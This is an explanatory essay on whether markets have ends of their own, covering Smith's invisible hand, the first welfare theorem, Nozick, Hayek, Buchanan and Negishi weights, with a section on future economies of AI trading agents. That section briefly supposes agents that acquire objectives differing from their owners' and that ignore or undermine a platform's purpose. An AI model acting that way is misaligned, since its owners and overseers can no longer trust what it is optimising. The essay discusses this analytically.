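# Do markets have ends of their own? Invisible-hand reasoning and economies of AI agents

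## Markets and outcomes that nobody intends

A market is an institution in which people and organisations exchange goods and services, usually for money. Traders intend much of what happens in markets, as when a baker sells a loaf or a family buys a house. But markets also produce results that nobody intended, such as a gradual rise in a trade's wages or a country's growing richer over a century. Economists and philosophers, usually starting from Adam Smith's sentence about a merchant, have long disagreed over whether these results are ends that markets pursue, by-products of trade, or purposes that observers and rule-makers read into markets.

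Adam Smith wrote that sentence in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), while arguing against restrictions on imports (Book IV, chapter ii). His merchant wants to invest his capital securely and profitably. He keeps it near home as long as profits are about equal, because there he can watch his goods, judge the people he deals with and use courts whose law he knows. Smith gives the example of an Amsterdam merchant shipping corn from Königsberg to Lisbon, who will pay to load part of the cargo twice so that it passes through Amsterdam, where he can see it himself. The merchant also wants profit, so he invests where the product will sell for the most.

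Smith then points out that a society's annual revenue equals the exchangeable value of everything its industry produces in a year, so a merchant who raises the value of his own product adds to that revenue. Capital he keeps at home also gives work to more of his countrymen than capital he sends abroad. In both cases, Smith argues, an invisible hand leads the merchant "to promote an end which was no part of his intention".

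Smith's argument infers a gain for society from each merchant's gain. This inference holds if extra profit reflects extra value rather than someone else's loss, and Smith knew that profit often comes at someone else's expense. The same chapter names merchants and manufacturers as the people who gain most from a monopoly of the home market, and argues that such a monopoly shrinks the nation's revenue. Smith says that Scotland could use hothouses to make very good wine at about thirty times the cost of buying it abroad. A ban on foreign wine might make some Scottish grower rich, but it would make Scotland poorer. Whether self-interest serves or injures the public therefore depends on the rules. The Fraser Institute's *The invisible hand* (2022), an introductory chapter on the passage, ties the argument to what Smith calls a "well-governed society". Where the law protects people and property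 and enforces promises, the only way to get something from other people is to offer them something they want.

### Whose end?

In the Fraser Institute chapter, the end that is not the merchant's is the public interest, which the chapter contrasts with the "personal and local" ends of individuals. This does not tell us who has that end, since something can be in a person's interest without anyone intending it, as rain is in a farmer's. Wight, in *The Treatment of Smith's Invisible Hand*, stays closer to the merchant's case and describes the unintended consequence as more investment at home, with higher output and employment.

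Many of Smith's first readers would have said that markets serve God's ends. Harrison, in *Adam Smith and the History of the Invisible Hand*, traced the phrase through the centuries before Smith and found that it most often referred to God's oversight of history and control of nature. He is more cautious about what Smith himself believed, and reports that scholars disagree. Spencer Pack thought the phrase was a rhetorical device, while Jacob Viner thought Smith's economics could not be understood without the theology. Denis (2005), in *The Invisible Hand of God in Adam Smith*, goes much further than Harrison, reading the hand as that of a god who has moulded human beings so that their behaviour always maximises the quantity of happiness in the world.

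*Unveiling Adam Smith's Invisible Hands* (2026) argues that Smith used the phrase "invisible hand" in three works from three distinct perspectives, so that no single theological reading fits them all. This is a better objection to a theological reading than Smith's view of happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy*, he rejected the idea that our decisions should aim at the greatest happiness of the greatest number. But that view is about what people should aim at, so it is compatible with a god who aims at the greatest total happiness.

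A more earthly candidate is also available in the aims of statesmen. Smith begins *Of Systems of Political Economy*, Book IV of his treatise, by stating that political economy "proposes to enrich both the people and the sovereign". Statesmen can hold that aim whether or not merchants share it.

### A market for eggs

Part of the trouble is that "end" has several meanings. A very small market is enough to distinguish them and to introduce the economic terms used in the dispute.

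Four farmers near a town can each supply one tray of eggs on a Saturday, and four households each want one. The households would pay at most £9, £7, £5 and £3. Supplying a tray costs the farmers £2, £4, £6 and £8. The *price* is what a buyer actually pays for a tray.

Not every price works equally well. At £4.50, three households want eggs and only two farmers will supply them. At £6.50, three farmers will supply eggs and only two households want them. At £5.50 two households want a tray and two farmers will supply one. This is a *competitive equilibrium*, meaning prices at which supply equals demand in every market when each trader takes prices as given. (Any price between £5 and £6 would do here.)

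*Total surplus* is the most buyers would have paid for the goods traded, minus what the goods cost to produce. In equilibrium it is (£9 + £7) − (£2 + £4) = £10. A third tray would go to a household that values it at £5 but would cost a farmer £6 to produce, so total surplus would fall to £9. If only one tray were traded, total surplus would be at most £7. The price isn't part of this calculation and only determines how the surplus is divided. At £5.50 a tray, the households gain £5 in total and so do the farmers.

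Economists call an allocation *Pareto efficient* if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Suppose the town gave away a tray by lottery, and the £3 household won it while the £9 household got none. The winner could sell the tray to the £9 household for £6 and both would gain, so the lottery's result was not Pareto efficient. After the Saturday trades at £5.50, no such deal remains. Neither notion has anything to do with need. The £3 household may be poor and hungry, and an allocation in which one person owns almost everything can still be Pareto efficient.

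*Economic growth* is a rise over time in the amount an economy produces. Statisticians usually express it as a yearly percentage, adjusted for changes in prices. If the whole town produces goods worth £1,000,000 this year and, at the same prices, £1,030,000 next year, its economy has grown by 3 per cent. The annual revenue in Smith's argument is the level of output, not its growth.

The egg market ends up Pareto efficient, as does every competitive equilibrium under certain conditions. This general result is the *first theorem of welfare economics*. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu independently gave the modern proof in 1951, according to an essay from the Econometric Society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013, revised 2025) lists among the conditions stable preferences, no effects on third parties, equal and open access to information, and no one-sided bargaining power.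 The theorem would not cover the egg market if the hens fouled a neighbour's stream, if one farmer knew his eggs were stale and the buyers did not, or if a single farmer bought out the others and set the price.

The same entry adds that the strict mathematical conditions never hold in practice. The economist Dani Rodrik took the theorem, with its long list of prerequisites, as proof that well-designed interventions can improve on market outcomes. Marginal Revolution's *The First Fundamental Theorem of Welfare Economics* (2007) replied that the conditions are sufficient for efficiency but not necessary, so a market that violates them may still be efficient. The reply is logically correct, but since the conditions never hold, the theorem alone can't show that any actual market is efficient, and one has to examine the market in question.

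The first welfare theorem and Smith's invisible hand concern different results, although people often treat the theorem as a rigorous version of Smith's idea. Smith's merchant raises the value of what the nation produces, while the theorem concerns Pareto efficiency. A Pareto-efficient economy may produce much less than it could, for instance because its members prefer free time to more goods. So two people who agree that markets promote an end nobody intends may have different ends in mind.

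### Four senses of "end"

"The market's end" can also mean at least four different things, which the discussion below keeps separate. This division is the report's own and isn't standard in economics or philosophy.

Someone who watched the egg market for a year might notice that two trays are sold nearly every Saturday, at about £5.50. This is a *regular outcome*, a result that the market tends to produce, and observing the sales is enough to establish it. Calling it the market's end in this sense does not imply that anything aims at it.

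The same two trades also yield the largest possible total surplus, £10. Total surplus is therefore a *maximand* of this market, meaning a mathematical function whose maximum coincides with the market's equilibrium. This is true even though none of the eight traders worked out the total, or could have done so without knowing what the others would pay or what their eggs cost. But it does not by itself show that the market aims to maximise surplus, just as a ball that comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl has minimised its height without trying to.

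The town council that licenses the stalls may want cheap fresh food for residents, or more customers for the shops around the square. Either would be an *assigned purpose*, which is something that designers, lawmakers or users want a market to achieve. People hold these purposes and can disagree about them. A purpose also remains when the market fails to achieve it, so cheap food is still what the council wanted even if eggs stay expensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on markets attributes a similar view to Hegel, Mill, Keynes and Rawls, who otherwise have little in common. They welcomed markets as instruments for certain aims, and left it to politics to determine the purpose, extent and limits of markets.

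Finally, a *goal* is a condition that a system itself acts to bring about, correcting its behaviour when the condition is not met. The farmers plainly have goals, since one who still has her tray at noon will drop her price. It is much less clear that the market has one. Suppose a flood keeps the £2 farmer at home. At £5.50 two households now want eggs and only one farmer will supply them, so the price rises to about £6.50, at which the £6 farmer finds it worth coming. Two trays change hands, as before. This can be seen as a system restoring its output after a disturbance, or as three farmers and four households each pursuing their own goals. The economists Friedrich Hayek and James Buchanan took the second view, and denied that a market has any purpose beyond those of the people in it.

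Once these senses are separated, some of the disagreement over Smith shrinks. Wight describes a regular outcome. Denis describes a quantity to be maximised, happiness, and a god whose goal is to maximise it. The opening of Book IV states an assigned purpose. All of these could be true of the same merchant at the same time, and evidence for one is not by itself evidence for the others. Proof that a market maximises something would not show that the market, or anyone, is trying to maximise it.

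### When the traders are AI agents

Smith's traders were people, but an *agent economy* is a set of markets in which AI agents make most of the trades, for people, firms or other agents. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks, here including buying, selling and bargaining, with little step-by-step direction. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of telling an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. To do this, the agent would have to choose goods, find suppliers and set prices without asking for instructions each time.

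In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. Each assistant has information about its user's preferences, both for this booking and for other pending requests. One gives way in exchange for virtual currency from the other, which it can later spend on something its user wants more.

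Parts of such an economy already exist. Algorithms set prices on digital platforms, and according to Hadfield and Koh, they entered Germany's retail petrol market in 2017. In stock markets, high-frequency trading programs respond to signals in fractions of a second. But these systems are narrow. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that a stock exchange full of them is a society of the firms that operate them, because the programs only execute strategies that people wrote beforehand.

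General-purpose agents are more recent. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which types, clicks and scrolls in a web browser as a person would, so it can in principle place an order in an ordinary online shop. Shared technical standards such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol help agents from different makers work together and use outside software. The evidence in these works on agents that bargain with each other comes mainly from experiments, in which the more capable agent tends to get the better deal.

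All three works treat a full agent economy as a prospect. Hadfield and Koh, writing in September 2025, say that agents may spread across the economy in the coming decade. Tomašev and colleagues think that on the current trajectory a vast agent economy will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human one. Lee and colleagues think that no population of agents is yet a society, which they say requires individual objectives, common rules, autonomy, and many members who keep interacting over time.

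If agents took over most of the trading, there would be another layer between the owner and the result. One could ask Smith's merchant what he wanted. But Hadfield and Koh explain that developers can specify an agent's objective only incompletely, much as the parties to a contract cannot write down every contingency, and so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A household may want good eggs at a low price, while its agent may have acquired a slightly different objective in training. The combined trades of thousands of such agents may produce a result that differs from both. Could trading agents jointly optimise an objective that none of them, and none of their owners, holds?

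If "optimise an objective" means maximising some quantity, markets can do it even without AI. The farmers and households maximised total surplus, though none of them cared about it. If the objective is instead a purpose assigned to the market, someone would have to hold that purpose, but it could be someone who takes no part in the trading, like the council. Tomašev and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which designers would anchor agent markets in socially beneficial objectives. The agents and their owners could serve such an objective without sharing it.

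An agent economy can also drift towards a result that nobody intended. Agents that buy for people will sometimes misjudge what those people want. Hadfield and Koh note that these mistakes distort prices little if the market is large, so that no single buyer moves the price much, and if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. But if most buying agents were biased towards one marketplace, their mistakes would not cancel out. Prices would no longer reflect how much the agents' owners want one thing relative to another, and production would follow the prices. The result could still be perfectly regular, and a mathematician might even find a function that it maximises.

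It is harder to show that a market has a goal. Lee and colleagues contrast a market with a team of agents that writes software together, in which one plans, another executes and another reviews. The team has a joint objective because its makers gave it one, and its members have no other objectives. Agents in a market have their own objectives, and can ignore or undermine the platform's purpose. To show that they shared a goal none of them held individually, we would at least have to disturb the outcome and find that the agents act to restore it. It is less clear whether we would also have to rule out that each agent was only pursuing its own objective, like the farmers after the flood.

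## Invisible-hand explanations and the case that markets have no ends

An *invisible-hand explanation* explains an orderly pattern by the actions of people who did not aim at it. The philosopher Robert Nozick took the name from Adam Smith in 1974. Such explanations go against a habit described by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that when we see things or people in good order, "we instinctively assume that someone has intentionally placed them in that way". His line appears at the head of Liberty Fund's *"Invisible Hand" Explanations of Society* (1982).

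Showing that nobody planned an order does not show that the order has no ends. Hayek and Buchanan believed that markets are unplanned and that they have no ends. Each had an argument for the second claim that goes beyond any invisible-hand explanation. If Buchanan's argument works, it also counts against some of what Hayek said in praise of markets.

### From separate actions to a pattern

One of the simplest invisible-hand explanations does not involve trade. *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) describes the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. Seventy people, 35 black and 35 white, live in a row of houses, one to a house, in random order. Each wants only that people of his own colour are not a minority in his neighbourhood, meaning his own house and the four on each side. Anyone dissatisfied moves to the nearest place where he would be satisfied.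 After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the row consists of six segregated clusters.

Nobody on the street wanted segregation, and nothing they wanted required it. A street on which black and white residents strictly alternated would have satisfied everyone too. Away from the ends of the street, each resident would find five houses of his own colour among the nine. The clusters came from where people happened to start and how they moved.

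The explanation proceeds in stages, beginning with individuals, their wants and beliefs, and their situation. Their wants must not include the final pattern. Their wants and beliefs explain their actions, which create a new situation in which they act again, and so on until the pattern emerges. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, whose 1978 article Curren discusses, called such explanations *aggregate* because they add up the separate actions of many people. She thought of them as chronicles of how a pattern emerged. Curren objects that a list of stages explains nothing until we know why each stage leads to the next, which he explains using principles of ordinary rationality. One such principle is that a person who wants something and thinks a certain action is the best way to get it will normally perform that action.

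Ullmann-Margalit also required that the individuals neither foresee nor intend the result, which Curren finds too strict. A trader in a competitive market might foresee that the price of beets will rise to a certain level, or even try to push it there, and still have no influence on it. Curren requires only that no one person foresees the pattern, tries to bring it about and has the power to do so. Smith's explanation would therefore still hold if the merchant knew that his investments raise the nation's revenue and was glad of it.

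Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, restates two processes he had identified twenty years earlier. In an *equilibrium process*, each part adjusts to its local conditions and thereby changes its neighbours' conditions, until the adjustments add up to a pattern. Schelling's street works like this. So does the egg market, when a flood keeps one farmer at home and the price rises until another finds it worth coming. In a *filtering process*, something eliminates whatever does not fit the pattern. Suppose farmers who lose money on their eggs give up keeping hens. After ten years, every farmer at the market produces a tray for less than the market price. Some of them planned carefully, while others happened to own good pasture and have no idea why they did well. The filter explains why all the remaining farmers have low costs, but not how any one of them achieved them.

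Nozick adds that the pattern produced by some people's adjustments can act as a filter on others. In the egg market, the price results from everyone's adjustments and also drives out the high-cost farmers.

Neither process gives the market an end. All the wants in these explanations belong to people. Adding that the street wanted to be segregated, or that the market wanted farmers with low costs, would explain nothing further. The clusters are only a regular outcome of the street. Most people would deplore them, and Nozick is clear that the notion of an invisible-hand explanation is descriptive, so an undesirable pattern can have one.

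But a market with an invisible-hand explanation may still have an end. Nozick himself asks what we should say about an institution that someone designs so that people with other aims will produce a pattern the designer chose. He then proposes an institution of his own, the "help chain", in which a government gives poor families vouchers for hours of help. A family can offer a voucher to anyone willing to teach or advise them, and the helper can then use it to get help from somebody else. The people who pass the vouchers along don't need a view about where the vouchers should end up, but the officials who issue them may well have one.

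Nozick leaves his question open, but it seems to have a fairly simple answer. The participants' aims explain who ends up helping whom, so that part has an invisible-hand explanation, but the officials' aims explain why the scheme exists. The scheme therefore has an assigned purpose, as does the egg market if the council licensed the stalls to get residents cheap food. An aggregate explanation removes the need for a planner inside the market, but it doesn't settle whether there is one outside.

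### Patterns that last because of what they do

Ullmann-Margalit's other type of explanation accounts for why an existing institution survives. Curren illustrates it with the sociologist Robert Merton's interpretation of the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. In this interpretation, the ceremonies periodically bring together the group's scattered members and strengthen their sense of belonging. This cohesion makes the group, and therefore its ceremonies, more likely to survive. The explanation doesn't require anyone to have introduced the ceremonies for this reason, or even to know that they have this effect.

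One could tell a similar story about markets. Different societies tried different ways of distributing food and tools. Those that let people trade fed more of their members, and other societies either copied them or lost out to them. If this were true, markets would exist today because they feed people.

This comes closer to giving markets an end than anything in Schelling's street example. Biologists reason about organs in much the same way. In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, Ayala (1970) describes natural selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for the end-directed structures of living things. He also argues that biology cannot do without teleological explanations, which explain a thing by the end it serves. For example, hearts exist because they pump blood, although nobody designed them to. Feeding people would be the *function* of markets in the same sense.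 An institution's function is then an outcome that it regularly produces and that partly explains why it still exists.

Even so, something can have a function without having a goal. Merton's interpretation does not require the Hopi to hold longer ceremonies when the group begins to drift apart. Similarly, a society might keep its markets because they once fed people well, even if nothing in those markets responds when people go hungry.

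It is also hard to show that markets have a function. An institution's survival is weak evidence that it has one, because a pattern can last without any selection. Schelling's clusters persist because everyone is satisfied where they are. The egg price stays at about £5.50 because no farmer or household can do better by insisting on another price. Curren argues that to understand why a pattern keeps itself going, we need to know how its parts work together, as the carburettor and ignition system do in a car engine. We can't learn that from the history of how the parts came together. He also doubts that there is a separate evolutionary type of explanation for social institutions, and argues that any real instances would be a special class of the aggregate type.

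Hayek sometimes told an evolutionary story of this kind, about groups whose rules of conduct made them more successful than others. But in *Hayek, Buchanan and the justification of the market*, Sugden (2024) argues that Hayek never developed a coherent theory of group selection and that these ideas do not help his main arguments.

People often confuse the two types of explanation, sometimes with political consequences. *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997) argues that conservatives who use the invisible hand against liberals and social planners fail to distinguish the two. For example, an economist might show that a practice arose without a plan. A reader might then infer that the practice must be good for something, since otherwise it would have died out, and conclude that planners should leave it alone. But that inference requires evidence about why the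 practice survived, and the economist gave evidence only about how it began.

Hayek is open to this charge. *Off the Hinges of Custom* (1988), a dissertation on invisible-hand theories of morality, traces functional theories in his social thought. Barry (1982), in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, thinks that Hayek largely succeeded in explaining markets but did less well with law, because there he mixed an account of how orders form with one of how rules survive. The price system coordinates people's actions in markets, but Barry says that law has no obvious counterpart, so a community can evolve into a dead end and may have to reason its way out. The economist Carl Menger had already seen the danger in the nineteenth century. He explained many institutions as the undesigned result of individual actions, but he judged them by their usefulness, and pointed out that common law had often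 harmed the common good and legislation had often improved it.

### Smith's watch

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith gave a warning that bears on both types of explanation (II.ii.3). It relies on an old distinction between the *efficient cause*, which is what brings a thing about, and the *final cause*, which is the end it serves. Smith writes that the wheels of a watch are so well adjusted to showing the hour that if they desired and intended to do it, "they could not do it better". Yet we ascribe that intention to the watchmaker, never to the wheels or the spring that drives them. Similarly, nobody imagines that blood circulates with the intention of keeping us alive.

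Smith thinks we are less careful when we explain minds. Our natural feelings often lead us to do what an enlightened reason would have recommended. We then assume that our reason caused the action, when the feeling did, and mistake God's wisdom for our own.

It is easy to make this mistake about Smith's merchant. His wish for security and profit is the efficient cause of his investing at home, and a larger national revenue is at most the final cause. A reader who admires the result might suppose that the merchant was a patriot. The watch should also discourage a second mistake, which is to reason that since no single wheel intends to point the hour, all the wheels together must. Likewise, if none of the traders intends the result, it does not follow that the market does.

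Still, the watch does have an end, because the watchmaker gave it one. So we cannot use the comparison to decide whether a market has an end until we know whether anything corresponds to the watchmaker. The passage favours a providential reading like that of Denis, who takes the invisible hand to be God's, since Smith says that the wisdom we see is God's. Defenders of a secular reading point to the later *The Wealth of Nations*, which, according to AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Religion*, never refers to an "Author of nature" or attributes a purpose to nature. On this reading, Smith also went to some lengths to show that one can accept his account of human nature without a teleological framework.

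These readings conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different books and because the argument about the merchant does not need God to produce the outcome. Someone who stops believing in a designer will conclude that the market has no assigned purpose, but will still expect it to work.

God may have had a different role in Smith's system, guaranteeing that the result is good. *Two rhetorical strategies of laissez faire* argues that Smith and Hayek both saw society as a whole whose properties come from the relations between its parts, so it is not obvious that leaving each part alone will benefit the whole. To recommend laissez-faire, they needed a "black box" to reconcile individual interests with the general interest, such as a deity or an evolutionary process. This objection is stronger against Hayek's evolutionary passages than against Smith's treatment of trade, because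 Smith defended free imports through particular cases, such as the Scottish wine example, and that kind of argument doesn't need a general guarantee.

### Hayek's argument from ranked ends

Hayek thought that even the word "economy" misleads people about markets. Strictly speaking, an economy is something like a household or a firm, which uses its resources for a single ranked set of ends. For the network of exchange that connects many households and firms he used the word *catallaxy*. As Barry explains the distinction, it contains an argument that markets have no ends:

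1. An organisation, such as a firm, uses its resources to serve a single ranked set of ends, and so has ends of its own.
2. A catallaxy serves the ends of everyone who trades in it. These are many and different, and nobody has ranked them.
3. So a catallaxy has no end of its own.

Hayek supported the claim about catallaxies with an argument about knowledge in his 1945 paper "The Use of Knowledge in Society", which Sugden discusses at length. Hayek pointed out that only the individuals concerned know how much their ends matter to them. They also know things about their circumstances that no planner could easily collect. Prices let people act on this scattered knowledge. If someone finds a new use for tin, its price goes up, and tens of thousands of people use less tin without knowing why it has become scarce. A canning factory and a toymaker both economise, and nobody has to decide whether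 canned food or toys are more important.

The argument goes together with a distinction between made and grown orders. A *made order*, such as a firm or an army, is the product of somebody's intention. A *grown order*, or spontaneous order, results from action under general rules without anyone planning it. On Menger's account, money is a grown order. In a barter economy, some goods are easier to exchange than others. A few perceptive people begin to accept those goods even when they have no immediate use for them, because they can trade them later. As others do the same, one good becomes money without needing agreement or legislation.

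The distinction is useful, but it concerns how an order began, and an order can acquire a purpose later. Walkers wear a path across a field without meaning to, and then the council paves it so that people can reach the station. Markets have a similar history. Nozick thinks that markets in the West grew gradually and largely without design, and he contrasts them with deliberate efforts in his own time to create markets where none existed. He also wonders what to say about the older markets if people now maintain them partly because of the results they seem to produce. Hayek cannot infer from the way such markets began that they have no purpose now.

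The argument about ranked ends also fails as it stands. Its conclusion follows only if nothing can have an end without having a ranked set of ends, and this isn't plausible. A thermostat keeps a room at one temperature and has nothing to rank. Something needs a ranking only if it has several ends that compete for the same resources. Some things also have a purpose while serving many unranked ends. People use a public library to read novels, look up the law or sit somewhere warm. Nobody has ranked these uses, but the town had a purpose in building the library.

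The contrast between organisations and markets is also less sharp than it looks. Households are one of Hayek's examples of organisations, but two parents can disagree for years about whether a new roof matters more than a holiday. And the egg market does in a way rank households, since the ones that would pay £9 and £7 get eggs and the ones that would pay £5 and £3 do not. Hayek could correctly reply that nobody held this ranking before the trading began, and that it would change if the poorest household came into money. No one allocates the eggs by consulting a ranking, as the manager of a firm might. Whether the allocation still maximises something is a mathematical question.

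Hayek's argument works better as an attack on one picture, in which the market is a very large firm and we can ask how well it is carrying out its plan. The market has no such plan, but that does not rule out regular outcomes, maximands or assigned purposes. It does not strictly rule out a goal either, though anyone who thinks the market has one would have to base it on something other than a ranking that its members share.

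### A person picked at random

Hayek did think we could judge markets by their results. In the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976), he wrote that policy should increase equally the chances of "any unknown member of society" to succeed in his equally unknown purposes. He concluded that the most desirable order is the one we would choose if we knew that pure chance would decide our initial position in it. He called the market a "wealth-producing game" and recommended its rules because they give people an interest in making the total product as large as possible, although nobody can predict his own share.

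Sugden observes that in these passages Hayek is talking about the aim of policy, so Hayek does not contradict himself. The market can lack a goal even if the people who choose its rules have one. But those people have then assigned the market a purpose, and we can judge any market by that purpose, including one that nobody designed.

The standard also has consequences that Hayek did not fully accept. Suppose a society has four positions, and a person has an equal chance of landing in each. Under one set of rules the yearly incomes are £20,000, £25,000, £30,000 and £35,000, an average of £27,500. Under freer rules they are £5,000, £25,000, £45,000 and £65,000, an average of £35,000. Someone who looked only at the average would choose the freer rules, but someone afraid of ending up with £5,000 might not. Now suppose the society keeps the freer rules but adds some insurance, which the people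 who do best pay for, and this weakens incentives a little. The incomes become £18,000, £25,000, £40,000 and £49,000, an average of £33,000. Many people who did not know their position would accept an average £2,000 lower to avoid the risk of ending up with £5,000.

This is close to what Sugden describes as Hayek's blind spot. Hayek wanted the state to guarantee a minimum income to people who could not earn one, but Sugden reads him as seeing this mainly as a duty of charity and a condition of political stability. Hayek denied that anyone has a moral claim to wealth that exists only because other people took risks to create it. Sugden replies that if everyone accepts the rules of the market as a kind of agreement that includes insurance, those who do badly have a claim under it. Hayek could avoid this conclusion by giving up the comparison with a person whose position is a matter of chance,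 but he would then lose one of his main reasons for thinking that the market is good for people in general, and not merely for those who do well in it.

### Buchanan's argument from process

Buchanan would have objected much earlier in the argument, to the idea that the market solves a problem for society. In "What Should Economists Do?" (1964), which Sugden compares with Hayek's work, he criticised Lionel Robbins's definition of economics as the study of how people use scarce means for their ends. Buchanan thought this definition leads economists to see the market as a device for allocating resources, and he wanted them to study exchange instead. While Robinson Crusoe is alone on his island, he has only a problem of allocation, such as how to divide his day between fishing and building a hut. When Friday arrives, the two of them can also make each other better off by agreement, even though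 their interests differ. For Buchanan, a market consists only of many such agreements, and it "is not a means toward the accomplishment of anything".

Sugden points out that Hayek does not fit on Buchanan's side of this divide. Hayek pictured the price system as a device, comparing it to a telecommunications network and its users to engineers who watch a few dials. He did not think anyone had designed the market, but Sugden describes his theory as reverse engineering, which means finding a mechanism and working out what problem it solves.

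So far Buchanan has offered only a different way of looking at markets, which an economist who prefers the older way need not adopt. He argued for it later, in a short note of 1982, *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, which disputes Barry's remark that spontaneous orders look like the product of an omniscient designing mind. Most economists would accept the comparison. They would say that if such a mind knew what everyone wanted and what resources there were, it could work out the market's result and impose it by decree, without any trade. On this view, the only advantage of markets is that no actual planner knows enough.

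Buchanan thought that this conceded far too much, because people form their preferences as they choose rather than consulting a complete list they already have. An economist can afterwards describe their choices as if they had maximised some function, but the function did not exist until they chose, so nobody could have known it beforehand. Even an omniscient designer could not reproduce the outcome, unless people lack free will. And if the outcome does not exist apart from the trading, economists should not treat the trading as a means of reaching it.

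In a 1991 article, Buchanan and the economist Viktor Vanberg wrote that the market economy as a whole "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything" and that there is no external, independently defined objective by which to evaluate its results. DBx, a former colleague of Buchanan's, quotes the passage on the blog Cafe Hayek and endorses it without reservation.

This argument goes further than Hayek's, which was that nobody could collect the facts about what people want. Buchanan said that some of those facts do not exist until people trade. The egg market was small enough for us to list what every household would pay and so show that the trades maximised total surplus. Buchanan would say that the list treated those amounts as settled before anyone had traded. Perhaps the household listed at £9 arrives at the stalls, sees some plums, and decides to make a tart that needs no eggs. Then it was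 never a fact that the household would pay £9, so a planner could not have discovered it.

How much this matters depends on the goods. A household that has bought eggs every Saturday for years has a fairly settled idea of what they are worth to it. With a new kind of good, or a career, people may not know what they want until they have to choose, and in these cases Buchanan's point is a serious difficulty for anyone who treats preferences as data. But he claimed that duplicating the result is logically impossible, which requires the further premise that nobody could know a free choice in advance. Many philosophers and theologians have rejected that premise.

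There is a larger gap in the argument. Even if nobody can specify the result of trading in advance, people may still be able to judge it afterwards. Two friends cannot write down beforehand what a good conversation between them will contain, and the conversation does not exist until they have it, but afterwards they can usually tell whether it was good. Likewise, we can count how many people in a town went hungry this winter, however they came by their preferences. Buchanan and Vanberg could answer that this is our standard and not the market's. That may well be right, but it would show only that the market has no objective of its own, and not, as they wrote, that we cannot evaluate its results by an objective from outside.

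### Can Buchanan call one market better than another?

Buchanan still judged markets. In the 1982 note he used the distinction between judging an arrangement by its outcome and judging it by its process. A market in which people trade freely is better, judged by its process, than one in which an official or a gang decides who may trade. Sugden imagines a third castaway, Saturday, who tries to stop Crusoe from trading with Friday so that she can strike a better bargain with Friday herself. Buchanan would tell her to leave them alone. He wrote that the wealth of nations had never interested him except as a valued by-product of a free society.

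This gives him an answer when one market involves coercion and the other does not. It helps less with the ordinary effects of trade on other people. Suppose a fifth farmer, whose eggs cost £3 a tray, joins the egg market. Households now buy three trays instead of two, at about £4.50 each instead of £5.50. The two farmers who were already selling lose £1 each, and the two households that were already buying save £1 each, so these effects cancel out. The newcomer gains £1.50, and a household that used to go without eggs gains 50p. Total surplus rises from £10 to £12. Economists call effects like the old farmers' loss *pecuniary externalities*, meaning gains and losses that people experience when other people's trades change prices.

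Sugden thinks Buchanan never dealt with these effects properly. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated politics as a kind of exchange and took unanimous agreement as the ideal for both. But the newcomer needs only his buyer's consent to trade. If markets required unanimity, nobody could complain about them, but the old farmers would presumably veto the newcomer. They might reasonably ask why they should accept rules that let other people undercut them. Hayek can answer that such rules make society richer and improve people's chances in general, including the farmers' own. Buchanan cannot easily say this, because it would make the market a means to an end.

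Buchanan usually justified rules by arguing that people have good reason to agree to them, so one might have expected him to say this about the farmers. Sugden finds it surprising that he never made this argument for the market. The closest he came was in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), where he explained how people who prey on one another might agree to respect property that they can trade. This shows that markets are better than predation, but not that they are better than other ways of organising an economy.

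The difficulty also arises when trade is voluntary in both markets being compared. Suppose one egg market lets farmers sell eggs of any age, and another requires them to stamp each egg with the date it was laid. Buchanan's best reply would be to ask which rule the traders would agree to before they knew how it would affect them. That standard does not require the market to have an objective. But the traders' reasons for agreeing would mostly concern results, such as fewer stale eggs or higher prices. So assessing the rules still involves their results, because those results matter to the people who choose the rules.

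Sugden ends by combining ideas from Buchanan, Hayek and the philosopher John Rawls. He takes from Buchanan the idea of the market as a space in which people are free to seek mutual benefit, from Hayek the account of how their separate actions create wealth, and from Rawls the idea of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage. If a political community chooses to use markets, he argues, it should do so on the public understanding that economic activity is directed at mutual advantage, and those who do least well should be entitled to some share of the wealth. The community thereby assigns the market a purpose. The farmers and households need not think about that purpose while they trade, because they hold it as citizens who choose the rules, not as traders.

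## What a market equilibrium maximises

By claiming that a market economy maximises nothing, Buchanan and Vanberg meant that it has no objective of its own. Their claim is therefore consistent with the egg market reaching the largest total surplus it could. For several kinds of market, economists have found a quantity that the equilibrium maximises in the mathematical sense. These quantities differ in what they measure and in whether anyone could have written them down before trading began.

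Total surplus was a suitable maximand for the egg market because it made sense to add up pounds. A household that saves £1 on a tray of eggs is hardly any richer, so it would still pay about the same for other things. In a whole economy, a change in prices can make some people much richer and others poorer, which changes what they would pay for almost everything. A maximand for the whole economy therefore needs a different unit.

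### Weights that come from the equilibrium

A person's *utility function* assigns a number to each bundle of goods, with higher numbers for bundles the person prefers. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that, under standard assumptions, a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. No other way of sharing out the economy's resources would give a higher sum with the same weights.

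A person's weight in this sum is 1 divided by the extra utility that one more pound would bring her. If a good costs £2, each person in equilibrium buys it until a little more would add only as much utility as spending the money on something else. At that point, the extra utility she gets from the good, per unit, is twice what she would get from one more pound. Multiplied by her weight, this comes to 2 for everyone, so moving some of the good from one person to another can't raise the sum.

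If people benefit from goods in the same way, an extra pound benefits a rich person less than a poor one, so the rich person gets the larger weight.

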